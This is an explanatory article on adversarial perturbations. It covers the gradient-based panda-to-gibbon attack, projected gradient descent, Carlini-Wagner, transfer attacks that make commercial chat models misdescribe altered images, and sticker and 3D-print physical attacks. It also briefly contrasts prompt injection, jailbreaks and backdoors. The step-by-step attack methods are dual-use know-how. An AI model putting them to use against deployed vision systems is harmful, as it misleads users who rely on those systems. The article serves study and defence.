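# Adversarial perturbations that change model outputs without changing human judgement, from stop-sign stickers to altered medical codes

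## What an adversarial perturbation is

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input, chosen so that a machine-learning model gives a wrong output while people still judge the input as before. The changed input is called an adversarial example. The change may be faint noise across a photograph, a few stickers on a road sign, a synonym in a doctor's note, or a different selection of billing codes on an insurance claim. In *Adversarial attacks on medical machine learning* (2019), Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues noted that researchers had found adversarial examples for practically every type of model they had examined, from simple statistical formulas to deep neural networks. Adversarial examples matter in practice because somebody may profit from the wrong output. They are also of scientific interest, because a model whose output flips over a change that people ignore must rely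 on something that people do not.

### Classifiers, loss and gradient

Most of the models in question are classifiers, which are functions that take in numbers and return one score for each of a fixed set of categories. A colour photograph 299 pixels wide and 299 pixels high enters an image classifier as 268,203 numbers, three for each pixel (red, green and blue), each between 0 and 255. The classifier returns a score for "panda", a score for "gibbon", and so on. The category with the highest score is the model's output, written f(x) for an input x.

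Engineers train such a model using a loss, L(x, y), a single number that is low when the scores favour the correct category y and high when they do not. The gradient of the loss shows how the loss would respond to a small change in each adjustable number. To train the model, engineers take the gradient with respect to its internal parameters and change those parameters so that the loss falls. An attacker leaves the parameters fixed, takes the gradient with respect to the input, ∇ₓL(x, y), and changes the input so that the loss rises. For the photograph, this gradient is a list of 268,203 numbers that shows which way to change each colour value.

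### Three conditions

Write δ for the change. It is an adversarial perturbation if three things hold:

1. f(x + δ) ≠ f(x): the model's output changes.
2. D(x, x + δ) ≤ ε: the change stays within a perturbation budget, where D measures the distance between the two inputs and ε is the limit.
3. h(x + δ) = h(x): people assign the altered input to the same category as the original, where h stands for human judgement.

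Most researchers also require that the model classified the original correctly.

The attacker then searches for δ. One version of the search fixes the budget and looks for the δ within it that maximizes L(x + δ, y). Another chooses a wrong category and looks for the smallest δ that makes the model output it. A computer can run either search and check the first two conditions, but checking the third requires people, and the usual formal definition leaves it out. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, count an altered input as adversarial if it lies within ε of the original and the model misclassifies it. They acknowledge that this definition assumes small changes don't alter the true category.

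Few researchers have tested that assumption. In *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?*, Sen, Zhu and colleagues (2019) surveyed 32 papers on attacks and found that 27, each with over a hundred citations, set the budget with a standard formula for the size of a pixel change. About a fifth of the 27 assumed that the formula matches human perception, half used it because earlier papers had, and the rest gave no reason. When Sen and colleagues tested the formulas with human observers, none matched what people perceived.

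The numerical size of a change can overstate or understate its effect on a viewer. Rotating a picture slightly, or shifting it sideways by one pixel, changes many pixel values but makes almost no visible difference. *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?* (2022) points out that a numerically small change can remove an important edge and so alter what people see. For example, if someone erases part of a handwritten 8 until it looks like a 3, a model that outputs "3" is correct, and an experiment that counts this output as an error overstates the attack's success.

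The third condition also doesn't require the change to be invisible. People may notice a change and still put the input in the same category, and such a change is called label-preserving. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) sort attacks by what the attacker has to preserve. For instance, someone illegally streaming a boxing match has to get past the copyright detector, but can crop the picture or add a wide border because the audience only wants to watch the fight. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product where an attacker would need a completely undetectable change and could not find a convincing one. Subtlety still often helps an attacker, though, because a change that nobody notices can keep working for longer.

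### Budgets for pixels, stickers, words and codes

For images, the most familiar budget caps the shift of each colour value separately. With ε = 8/255, a common choice, each value may move by at most 8 steps on the scale from 0 to 255, or about 3% of the range, but all 268,203 values may move at once. In notation this is ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε, where the ∞-norm is the largest single shift. Two other measures are also common. The 2-norm is the square root of the sum of the squared shifts, so limiting it still allows a large shift in a few places if the rest of the image barely changes. The 0-norm is the number of values that change, regardless of how much. These budgets simplify what a real attacker might do, and Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, call this a "toy" problem that remains largely unsolved after a decade of work.

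A printed sticker exceeds the per-pixel cap because white paper on a red sign changes the pixel values by a large part of the scale. Its limits are its area and where it goes. Gilmer and colleagues remark that the well-known altered stop signs are "small" only by the 0-norm, which counts the pixels the stickers cover. Unlike noise in a digital file, a sticker also has to keep working as the distance, angle and light change.

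A word can't be shifted by 3%, so attacks on text count the words that the attacker adds or replaces, and they often allow only synonyms as replacements. Finlayson and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary program that rates a patient's risk of opioid abuse. Replacing "back pain" with "lumbago" and "alcohol abuse" with "alcohol dependence" in the patient's note lowers the rating from high to low. The example also shows how easily an attack can violate the third condition, since psychiatric manuals long treated abuse and dependence as two separate diagnoses.

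A list of diagnosis codes works like a row of on/off switches, one for each code in the International Classification of Diseases (ICD). Carlini and colleagues suggest the 0-norm for such inputs, which here is the number of switches the attacker flips. In another illustration by Finlayson and colleagues, a payer (the insurer or public programme that approves or denies a claim) denies a claim that lists metabolic syndrome, heart disease and obesity. The biller replaces metabolic syndrome with three of its components, high blood pressure and two disorders of blood fats, and the payer approves the claim. This takes four flips, one off and three on. The number of flips cannot guarantee that people's picture of the patient stays the same, as it must.

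### From spam filters to image networks

The idea began with junk mail. Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004), in *Adversarial Classification*, described spam filtering as a game between a filter and a spammer who pays a cost for every change to a message. Their filter used naive Bayes, a simple method in which each word carries a weight:

ln [ P(word | spam) / P(word | legitimate mail) ]

Words more typical of spam have positive weights, and words more typical of ordinary mail have negative ones. The filter adds up the weights and blocks the message if the total exceeds a threshold. A spammer who knows the weights can work out the fewest changes needed to get the message through. If the spammer can only add words, this means adding the words with the most negative weights first until the total is low enough.

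Dalvi and colleagues tried this on 2,412 legitimate messages and 481 spam messages, with a limit of 20 words. The original filter missed 94 of the spam messages, but it missed all 481 once the spammer could add words. When the spammer instead swapped words for synonyms from WordNet, a lexical database, the filter missed 408. Dalvi and colleagues then built a filter designed to counter these changes, which missed 93 messages with added words and 164 with synonyms. This improvement depends on each side knowing the other's costs and methods, which they considered unlikely in practice. They also assumed that a message with extra words or synonyms would still sell the product to its reader.

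Nine years later Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, found the same weakness in the networks that had just transformed image recognition, and coined the term "adversarial examples". They picked a wrong category l and used the loss to search for the smallest change r such that f(x + r) = l. For one set of photographs they picked "ostrich", and the network labelled every altered photograph as an ostrich. Biggio and colleagues independently developed a similar method the same year.

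Spammers had been evading filters for years, so the 2004 result gave a mathematical description of a familiar problem. The 2013 result was more surprising, because the networks classified ordinary photographs very well and, on some collections of images, nobody could tell the altered picture from the original by eye. Simple linear classifiers, such as the spam filter, have the same problem, so *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) argued against blaming the networks' depth.

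### What the attacker knows and wants

A description of an attack has to include what the attacker knows, wants and can change. Security researchers call this the threat model.

In a white-box attack, the attacker has full access to the model's internals. Dalvi's spammer, who knows the weight of every word, is an example. Few real attackers know this much, but researchers study the case because it shows the worst that could happen and because, as Carlini and colleagues argue, a defender should not count on keeping a system's design secret.

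A black-box attack works without that access. An attacker might send altered photographs to a commercial image-recognition service and keep the alterations that lower the score it returns for the correct category. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, reports in its taxonomy of attacks that recent methods typically need fewer than a thousand such queries. Some attackers do no calculation at all. NIST cites a study of 4,600 samples that a commercial phishing-page detector had marked as uncertain. The researchers identified 100 adversarial examples among them, and the attackers had mostly cropped, masked or blurred images.

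In a transfer attack, an attacker who lacks access to the target model computes the perturbation on a surrogate model they control, then uses that perturbation against the target. Szegedy and colleagues had already found that images altered to fool one network often fooled others with different designs or training data.

The ostrich pictures came from a targeted attack, which succeeds only if the model gives one particular wrong output. An untargeted attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong output. Making a model label a cat as a dog is harder than making it give any label except "cat".

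For this reason an attack success rate, the share of attempts that produce the output the attacker wanted, means little on its own. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI systems that act in the physical world, warns against comparing such rates across different threat models or aims. A 60% rate for a targeted black-box attack would be far more alarming than the same rate for an untargeted attack with full access. The rate is also only a lower bound on the model's vulnerability under those conditions, since a better search might succeed where the first failed.

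### What falls outside the definition

Every classifier makes errors on unaltered inputs, and NIST excludes these errors from its taxonomy. High accuracy on unaltered inputs does not protect a classifier from adversarial perturbations, since the altered photographs of 2013 fooled networks that were very good at their task.

Adversarial perturbations also differ from random noise. In a comparison by Szegedy and colleagues, a model's accuracy on handwritten digits was 51% under heavy random noise but 0% under much fainter noise computed to fool it. Such a perturbation would almost never arise by chance, so testing with random inputs tends to miss it. Carlini and colleagues calculate that if a system fails one time in a billion, a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of revealing the fault.

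In a poisoning attack, the attacker adds false or misleading examples to the training data, so the trained model is itself defective. An adversarial perturbation leaves the model unchanged. Backdoor attacks have features of both, because the attacker first trains the model to react to a pattern and later places that pattern in an input. A sticker that triggers a backdoor could look just like an adversarial sticker, and you could tell them apart only by knowing how the model was trained.

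Prompt injection is a separate case, in which someone types an instruction such as "approve this claim" into a document in the hope that a language model will obey it. Anyone can read the instruction, and if it works, it works because the model treats it as a command. A jailbreak, a prompt that gets a language model to produce material its developer has forbidden, is even further from the definition. Rando and colleagues explain that limits on the change made sense for images because the right answer depends on the input. If the attacker replaces the cat with a dog, "dog" is the correct answer. The material a jailbreak seeks is forbidden whatever the prompt, so there is no original prompt to stay close to. The three conditions do apply to a language model that sorts patients' messages into urgent and routine, because each message has a right answer, just as each image does for an image classifier.

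## Invisible noise in a photograph

The best-known adversarial example is a photograph of a panda. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Ian Goodfellow, Jonathon Shlens and Christian Szegedy added faint noise to the photograph, and GoogLeNet, a neural network that sorts pictures into a thousand categories, classified the result as a gibbon. The noise changes each colour value by 0.007 on the network's internal scale. That is the smallest step an ordinary image file can record, one part in 255, and it is too small for a person to see.

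Goodfellow and his co-authors computed the noise in a single step. They used a much simpler kind of model, one that only multiplies and adds, to explain why the noise works.

### Why tiny changes add up

Take a linear model that decides between "panda" and "gibbon" with one score:

s(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Each x is a colour value from the photograph and each w is a fixed weight. A positive score means "panda" and a negative score means "gibbon". If an attacker adds a change δ to the photograph, the score shifts by w₁δ₁ + w₂δ₂ + … + wₙδₙ. The terms in this sum don't affect one another, so the attacker can choose each δᵢ separately. With a limit of ε on each value, the choice that lowers the score most is to move every value by the full ε against the sign of its weight:

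δᵢ = −ε · sign(wᵢ)

Here sign(wᵢ) is +1 for a positive weight and −1 for a negative one. Every term now pulls the score down, by ε|wᵢ|, and the total shift is

ε · (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|) = ε · m · n,

where m is the average size of a weight. Adding more pixels leaves the largest single change at ε, but the shift in the score keeps growing with n.

A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 values. Suppose every weight has size 0.001, ε is 0.007, and the model gives the original photograph a score of 1. Changing one value by ε moves the score by only 0.000007. Changing every value by ε in the direction that lowers the score moves it by 150,528 × 0.001 × 0.007, or about 1.05. The score falls from 1 to about −0.05, and the output changes from "panda" to "gibbon".

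Suppose the attacker tosses a coin for each value to decide whether to add or subtract 0.007. About half the terms raise the score and half lower it, so they nearly cancel. The shift averages zero, and its typical size is the standard deviation of the sum. The terms are independent, so their variances add up to n(εm)², and the standard deviation is √n · εm. The square root of 150,528 is about 388, so random noise typically shifts the score by 388 × 0.000007, or about 0.003, and the model still outputs "panda".

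The chosen change is therefore stronger than random noise of the same size by a factor of

εmn / (εm√n) = √n ≈ 388.

To match the effect of the adversarial perturbation, random noise would have to move each value by about 388 steps, but the scale in an image file has only 255. The advantage over random noise is smaller for smaller pictures. It is only a factor of 28 for a 28-by-28-pixel grey image of a handwritten digit.

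The equal weights simplify the arithmetic, but the effect does not depend on them. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a real linear classifier to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. It got 1.6% of ordinary digits wrong and 99% of the altered ones. They used a much larger ε here, a quarter of the range from black to white. People can still read the altered digits because almost every pixel is clearly ink or paper. The pattern of changes, which is the sign of each weight, looks nothing like the difference between a 3 and a 7.

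### One step along the gradient

GoogLeNet is far from linear as a whole. Over a very short distance, though, a straight line approximates its loss well:

L(x + δ, y) ≈ L(x, y) + ∇ₓL(x, y) · δ

The gradient now does the job that the weights did in the linear model, and the same reasoning applies. To raise the loss as much as possible within the budget, the attacker moves each value by ε in the direction of the gradient's sign:

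δ = ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y))

This is the fast gradient sign method, which produced the panda. It needs one gradient, which takes about as much computation as one small step of ordinary training. The review *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) describes both the original method and a targeted form. In the targeted form, the attacker replaces the correct label with the desired wrong label t and subtracts instead of adding, δ = −ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, t)), to lower the loss for t.

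Goodfellow and colleagues took the success of such a crude method as evidence for their explanation. Engineers build networks from parts that behave almost linearly because these are easier to train, but the same property lets small changes add up. A deeper network for handwritten digits misclassified 89.4% of the altered images, with an average confidence of 97.6%. Other researchers have since proposed different explanations, but whichever is right, many small changes can still add up to a large one.

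The approximation fails further from the original photograph. The survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) reports that one-step attacks on ImageNet, the standard collection of labelled photographs, produced error rates of about 63–69% for budgets from 2 to 32 steps out of 255. Increasing the budget sixteenfold made little difference, probably because the gradient at the original photograph is a poor guide to the loss so far away.

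### Many small steps

The obvious remedy is to take a short step, compute the gradient again and continue. Alexey Kurakin and colleagues introduced a version of this, and Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, developed it into the standard test of a classifier's robustness, projected gradient descent. It works as follows:

1. Choose a random starting picture within the budget around the original.
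2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current picture.
3. Move every colour value by a small step α in the direction of the gradient's sign.
4. If any value is now more than ε from the original, bring it back to the limit.
5. Return to step 2, and stop after a set number of rounds.

In notation, one round is

xₖ₊₁ = Π( xₖ + α · sign(∇ₓL(xₖ, y)) ),

where Π, the projection, stands for step 4. (The method climbs the loss. The word "descent" comes from treating this as going down the negative of the loss.)

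Mądry and colleagues compared the two methods on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in ten categories, allowing each pixel value to change by at most 8 steps out of 255. Their larger network classified 95.2% of the unaltered pictures correctly. The one-step method reduced accuracy to 32.7%. Projected gradient descent reduced it to 4.1% after seven rounds and only slightly further, to 3.5%, after twenty.

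A search of this kind can get stuck on a low peak in the loss when a much higher one exists within the perturbation limit. Mądry and colleagues tested for this by restarting the search from 100,000 random points around each of several pictures. The runs ended at many points far apart from one another, but the loss was nearly the same at all of them. The team concluded that an attacker who relies on gradients is unlikely to do much better, though they could not rule out a few isolated higher peaks.

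The stronger search, projected gradient descent, matters most to people who test models, because a weak attack can make a fragile model look safe. When Mądry and colleagues trained the same network on pictures altered by the one-step method, it correctly classified 95.1% of new pictures altered that way, but 0.0% of those altered by projected gradient descent.

### The smallest change that works

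Projected gradient descent answers the question of how much damage an attacker can do within a fixed budget. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, instead fixed the wrong label t and looked for the smallest change that produces it. A computer cannot easily search for this directly, since the label stays the same for a while and then suddenly jumps, and so gives no hint of which way to go. Carlini and Wagner replaced the condition "the label is t" with a quantity that changes smoothly:

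minimize ‖δ‖² + c · g(x + δ)

g(x′) = max( largest score of any other label − score of t, 0 )

The first term is the squared 2-norm, which measures the size of the change. In the second, g measures how far the target label's score is below the highest score. If "panda" scores 9, "gibbon" scores 4 and every other label scores lower, then g is 5 for the target "gibbon". As the search changes the picture, this gap shrinks. Once "gibbon" has the highest score, g is zero and only the size of the change matters, so the search reduces the change until "gibbon" is barely ahead.

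The constant c balances the two terms. If it is too small, the search leaves the picture unchanged, and if it is too large, the size of the change has no influence on the search. Carlini and Wagner therefore ran the attack repeatedly, using binary search to move c towards the smallest value that still succeeded. They also had to keep every colour value between 0 and 1, so they wrote the altered picture as ½(tanh(w) + 1) and searched over w. Because tanh always lies between −1 and 1, any w gives a valid picture. Finally, they rounded the colours to the 256 levels of an image file and, where rounding made the attack fail, adjusted single values until it worked again.

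An attack's success can depend on whether it uses a classifier's raw scores or the probabilities computed from them. When the classifier is almost certain of "panda", small changes to the picture barely move the probabilities. In Carlini and Wagner's measurements, the gradient of an objective based on probabilities averaged about one millionth at the original picture and about one half at the nearest adversarial example, so an attack that follows this gradient has little to guide it at the start. Defensive distillation, a training method then regarded as a promising defence, had benefited from this. It made the raw scores about a hundred times larger, computers rounded the tiny gradients to zero, and the success rate of earlier attacks fell from 95% to 0.5%. Carlini and Wagner's attack uses the raw scores, and it succeeded on every picture they tried.

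They also attacked Inception v3, a network for ImageNet, using 1,000 photographs it had classified correctly and wrong target labels drawn at random. The attack always reached the chosen label. The version that limits the largest shift needed an average shift of 0.006 of the range, or about one and a half steps out of 255. The one-step method reached the chosen label in only 2% of cases, even though it could use any ε. An attack with many small steps reached it in 99%, with an average shift of 0.01, so the new attack's main advantage over many-step attacks was that it changed the picture less. A third version limited the number of altered pixels and needed to change an average of 410 out of 89,401. The attack was slow by the standards of the time but never took more than a few minutes per picture.

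### Attacks without access to the model

These methods all need the gradient, which a company that sells access to a model does not reveal. An attacker can estimate one entry of the gradient by raising one colour value slightly, submitting the picture and measuring how the score for "panda" changes. Estimating every entry this way for a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels would take more than 150,000 queries per step, so practical attacks instead test random patterns that alter many values at once.

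Some services return only a label. *One Attack to Fool Them All* (Nie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists several attacks for this case, including the Boundary Attack. This attack starts with a picture that the model already labels "gibbon", such as a photograph of a real gibbon. The attacker moves this picture towards the panda in small steps, undoing any step that changes the label, until it looks like the panda but is still labelled "gibbon". Such attacks need no knowledge of the model, but sending thousands of almost identical pictures is expensive, and a service can easily notice them coming from one customer.

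A transfer attack can avoid querying the target model by computing the noise on a surrogate model. Mądry and colleagues tested such attacks between two separately trained CIFAR-10 networks, one ten times as wide as the other. Noise computed on the narrow network cut the wide one's accuracy from about 95% to 10.9%, and noise computed on the wide network cut the narrow one's accuracy from about 93% to 1.4%. They also found that the gradients of separately trained networks on the same picture pointed partly in the same direction, so a change that raises the loss of one tends to raise the loss of the other.

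The two networks had the same design and training pictures, which makes transfer about as easy as it can be. Transfer to a commercial model is harder because the model differs from any surrogate in ways an outsider doesn't know, and targeted attacks are harder still.

### Chat models that read images

A chat model that accepts photographs writes its answers freely instead of choosing from a fixed list of categories. An image encoder turns the photograph into lists of numbers that represent its content, and a language model writes an answer from those numbers and the user's question. An attacker who wants a wrong description can try to make the encoder represent one photograph as if it were another. The encoders in commercial products are secret, but good ones are freely available, especially the CLIP family, which were trained to give a picture and its caption similar representations.

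Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline*, used three CLIP encoders as surrogates. They paired each of 100 photographs with a second, unrelated photograph, the target picture, and tried to make chat models describe the first as if it were the second. If E(x) is an encoder's representation of a picture, the attack looks for the δ within the budget that maximizes

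cos( E(x + δ), E(target picture) ),

averaged over the three encoders. The cosine is 1 when two representations point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated.

Earlier attacks had used nearly the same formula with little success. Li and colleagues found that the noise in the failed attacks was spread evenly over the picture and contained no recognizable detail. In about a fifth of the failures, the chat model described something vague, such as a "blurry" or "abstract" image. To fix this, their attack crops a random piece of the altered photograph, between half and all of it, in each of 300 steps. It then enlarges the piece to full size and makes it more similar to a random piece of the target picture, so different parts of the photograph acquire different details of the target. Matching the whole pictures gave a higher similarity on the surrogates but the lowest success on the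 chat models, which suggests that the noise was fitted to quirks of the surrogates.

To score an attempt, Li and colleagues asked the same chat model to describe both the altered photograph and the target picture. A language model then rated the similarity of the two descriptions from 0 to 1, and a rating above 0.3 counted as success. With pixel changes limited to 16 steps out of 255, the attack succeeded on 95% of the pairs against OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, 78% against Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, 29% against Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and 37% against Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The best earlier attack had reached 42% on GPT-4o.

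The rates depended heavily on how large a change was allowed. At 8 steps they were 82% for GPT-4o and 5% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and at 4 steps they were 26% and 1%. The panda needed only a single step, but its attackers had GoogLeNet's own gradient. Much of the extra noise was needed because these attackers had no access to the target models.

### Tests on the models of 2026

Those chat models are now several generations old. The same group repeated the experiment on newer ones in *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026), testing both the 2025 attack and an improved successor.

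The 2025 attack was inefficient because the gradients for two overlapping crops were almost unrelated from one step to the next. The encoders cut a picture into a fixed grid of square patches, so shifting the crop by a few pixels puts different pixels into every patch and produces a very different gradient. The new attack averages the gradients of ten crops before each step. The parts specific to one crop largely cancel, as random noise does in the linear model, and the part common to all the crops remains. The new attack also adds two pictures that resemble the target as further targets, and uses a better mix of surrogates. On one consumer graphics card, a light version of it takes about 24 seconds per picture, compared with 22 for the original attack.

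Zhao and colleagues report these success rates for a budget of 16. They did not include Claude Sonnet 5.5 in the larger test.

| Model | 2025 attack, 100 pairs | New attack, 100 pairs | 2025 attack, 1,000 pairs | New attack, 1,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 40% | 60% | 28% | 53% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 40% | 61% | 26% | 52% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 24% | 76% | 32% | 61% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 85% | 97% | – | – |
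| Grok 4.7 | 95% | 98% | 87% | 97% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 88% | 95% | 72% | 88% |

The results on 1,000 pairs are more reliable than those on 100, where chance can easily move a rate by five points or more. When Zhao and colleagues repeated the new attack on GPT-6 Luna with the same settings, the rate ranged from 58% to 76%.

Newer models have not become steadily harder to fool. The 2025 attack's success rate fell from 98% of pairs against GPT-5 to 40% against GPT-6 Astra, but rose from 29% against Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 85% against Claude Sonnet 5.5. The model that rates the descriptions also changed between these tests, which may explain part of either change but is unlikely to explain two large changes in opposite directions. *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment* (2026) reports a smaller comparison in which newer Claude models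 were also easier to fool, with one attack succeeding on 69.2% of attempts against Claude 4.6 and 76.5% against Claude 4.7. Outsiders can only guess at the reasons because the companies keep the designs of their encoders secret.

Other groups have improved the attack. Nie and colleagues noticed that earlier attacks compare pictures only at the encoder's final layer, although several layers before it also represent a picture's content in a form that different models share. Their attack uses all of these late layers. It succeeded in 77.1% of cases on average across ten leading commercial models, compared with 36.2% for the 2025 attack with the same three surrogates. In one demonstration, six commercial models described a single altered picture as the market scene the attackers had chosen, and answered questions about it accordingly. *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for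 Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) reports an average success rate of 66.7% over three versions of GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash, with 1,000 pairs for each. The attack in *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026) can combine transfer with a limited number of queries. The target's answers help the attacker decide where in the picture to concentrate the noise when using the surrogates to create it.

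Longer reasoning has not helped much. Li and colleagues found that attacks succeeded 94% of the time against o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model. They suggested that such models reason in text after the encoder has misread the picture. Its successor, o3, can zoom in on parts of an image. In some of Zhao and colleagues' tests, o3 flagged the altered area as uncertain and inspected it, but its final answer stayed close to the target picture. Nie and colleagues report that setting current models to reason harder gave no reliable protection and sometimes strengthened the effect.

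### What counts as a success

All these percentages depend on how similar two descriptions must be to count as a match. The threshold of 0.3 is generous. If the target picture shows a child eating cake, a description of a child at a table might pass. Li and colleagues also had people list keywords for each target picture. GPT-4o's description contained all of them in only 13% of cases, compared with the headline rate of 95%. By the same measure, the new attack succeeded in 20% of cases on GPT-6 Astra and 48% on Claude Sonnet 5.5.

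*Multi-Paradigm Collaborative Adversarial Attack Against Multi-Modal Large Language Models* (2026) sets the threshold at 0.5. In an additional test, *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) raises it to 0.9, which requires a description almost identical to that of the target picture. At this level, the 2025 attack succeeded in 0.3% to 3.1% of cases on six commercial models, and the paper's own, stronger attack succeeded in 3.3% to 12.1%. An attacker can therefore rarely dictate a full description. But a description that scores below 0.9 may still be badly wrong about the original photograph, which is enough for an attacker who only wants the model to be wrong.

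The noise is also easier to see than the panda's. Zhao and colleagues showed people 50 pictures, half of them altered by the new attack, and asked which had been altered. At a budget of 16, people spotted 42% of the altered pictures and wrongly suspected only 2% of the clean ones. At a budget of 8, they spotted 27.4%. These viewers knew they were looking for noise, so a casual user would probably notice less. A smaller budget hides the noise better but weakens the attack. At a budget of 8, the attack succeeded on 44% to 51% of pairs against the three GPT-6 models. At a budget of 4, it succeeded on at most 20% against those models and 57% against Grok 4.7.

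Every one of these attacks requires the attacker to supply the image file. Some loss of image quality does little to weaken the attack. After ordinary JPEG compression, the new attack still succeeded on 97% of pairs against GPT-4o and 68% against Claude 3.7. If users take a photograph with their own camera, the attacker has no file to alter and must change the object being photographed instead.

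## Stickers on a stop sign

The usual example of an altered object is a stop sign. In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (2017), Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues put black and white stickers on a real stop sign, and a neural network classified it as a 45 mph speed limit sign.

### Why pixel noise fails on a real object

The noise that changed the panda's label to gibbon has an exact value for every pixel, and a camera photographing a printed copy does not preserve those values. At a distance, one camera pixel covers many printed dots and records roughly their average, so a dot that is slightly too dark cancels a neighbour that is slightly too light. A change of angle squeezes the pattern, and sun or shade changes its brightness. Printers can produce only some colours and get many of those slightly wrong. A shift of one step in 255 may be too faint for the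 camera to register. Digital attacks also usually alter the background along with the object, but an attacker cannot print noise on the sky behind a road sign.

Some adversarial noise survives printing. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, printed altered photographs on an office printer, photographed the pages roughly head-on with a phone, and gave the cropped results to Inception v3. Printing made almost no difference to a one-step attack that changed pixel values by up to 16 out of 255. The network correctly classified 36.3% of the altered files and 36.4% of the photographs of them. A targeted attack with many small steps reduced accuracy to 1.0% on the files but only to 60.0% on the photographs, compared with 71.1% on photographs of the unaltered pictures. Kurakin and colleagues suggest that attacks with many steps rely on finer details,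 which printing and photographing destroy.

An attacker can avoid much of this loss by accounting for the printer and camera when computing the noise. In a similar experiment in *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (2024), printing destroyed ordinary noise of 2 to 16 steps, but noise computed this way often reduced accuracy to zero.

Another solution is to change a small area a lot. In *Accessorize to a crime*, Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues (2016) printed patterns on glasses frames that let the wearer evade a face-recognition program or pass for someone else. But the wearer faced the camera in steady conditions, while a car's view of a sign changes constantly.

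In *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection*, Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017) tested the effect of distance. They printed stop signs on A4 paper and photographed them from half a metre and from a metre and a half. At half a metre, an object-detection program found 65% of the unaltered signs and 29% of those altered by a many-step attack. At a metre and a half, it found 28% and 27%. The alterations made almost no difference at that distance, but the test was not sensitive because the program missed most of the unaltered signs too. Lu and colleagues concluded that a car would misread such a sign only from a narrow range of distances. They asked whether anyone could make a pattern that works under most viewing conditions.

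### Averaging over many views

One way to make such a pattern is to search for the change that works best on average over many views. Suppose one pattern raises the score for the wrong label by 9 points at one distance but lowers it by 1 point at each of four others, for an average gain of 1 point. Another pattern adds 3 points at all five distances, so its average gain is 3 and the search selects it over the first.

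Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, called this method Expectation Over Transformation and demonstrated it on a 3D-printed turtle. They kept the turtle's shape and changed only the colours on its surface, aiming for the label "rifle", which they had picked at random. Each round of the search worked as follows:

1. Choose a batch of 40 views at random, each with its own rotation, camera distance, lighting, background colour, camera noise and printing error.
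2. Draw the turtle on the computer as it would look in each view.
3. Compute the average score for "rifle" over the batch, and the gradient of that average with respect to the surface colours.
4. Change the colours slightly in the direction that raises the average.

If x is the original colouring, x′ the altered one and v(x′) a picture of the turtle from view v, the search maximizes the average over all views of

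log P(rifle | v(x′)) − λ · d( v(x′), v(x) ).

P is the probability the network gives to "rifle". The distance d compares the altered and original turtles in the same view, using a colour scale designed to match human perception, and λ sets the weight of that difference. The gradient is easy to compute because each pixel in a rendered view is a weighted sum of surface colours plus a constant.

Athalye and his co-authors then printed the turtle and photographed it 100 times from many sides. Inception v3 classified it as a rifle in 82 photographs, as some other wrong class in 16, and as a turtle in 2. A baseball designed to be classified as espresso was classified that way in 59 photographs and as a baseball in 10. The network had classified unaltered prints of both objects correctly every time.

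Athalye and colleagues found that covering a wider range of views generally requires a larger change to the object, and success isn't guaranteed outside the chosen range. For the turtle, that range included every rotation, but the longest camera distance was only a fifth greater than the shortest. By comparison, a stop sign looks about eight times as wide from 5 feet as from 40.

### Robust Physical Perturbations, term by term

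Eykholt and colleagues developed a similar method for road signs at about the same time and named it Robust Physical Perturbations, or RP2. It looks for the change δ that minimizes

λ‖M·δ‖ₚ + NPS(M·δ) + averageᵢ L( xᵢ + Aᵢ(M·δ), t ).

M is the mask, a grid of zeros and ones the same size as the network's input. Multiplying δ by M removes the change wherever the mask is zero, so the attack alters only the areas under the stickers. To choose those areas, the team first ran the search with a mask covering the whole sign and a penalty on the sum of the absolute changes. This penalty favours a few concentrated changes, whose locations showed where the classifier was most sensitive. They then placed sticker shapes over those areas and ran the search again.

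The first term limits the overall size of the change, again weighted by λ. The second is a printability penalty, the non-printability score, which comes from the work on eyeglass frames:

NPS = Σₚ Πᵩ |p − q|

Here p runs over the colours in the stickers and q over the colours the printer can produce. If a sticker colour exactly matches a printable one, one factor is zero, so the product is zero and that colour adds no penalty. A colour far from every printable colour adds a large penalty.

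The third term is the average over viewing conditions. Each xᵢ is a picture of the stop sign. Some are real photographs taken in different light, from different distances and angles, and others include simulated changes in brightness, cropping and position. The function Aᵢ turns and shrinks the stickers to match the sign in picture i. L is the loss for the target label t, here "Speed Limit 45". Since δ is the same in every picture, the search has to find one set of stickers that works across all of them.

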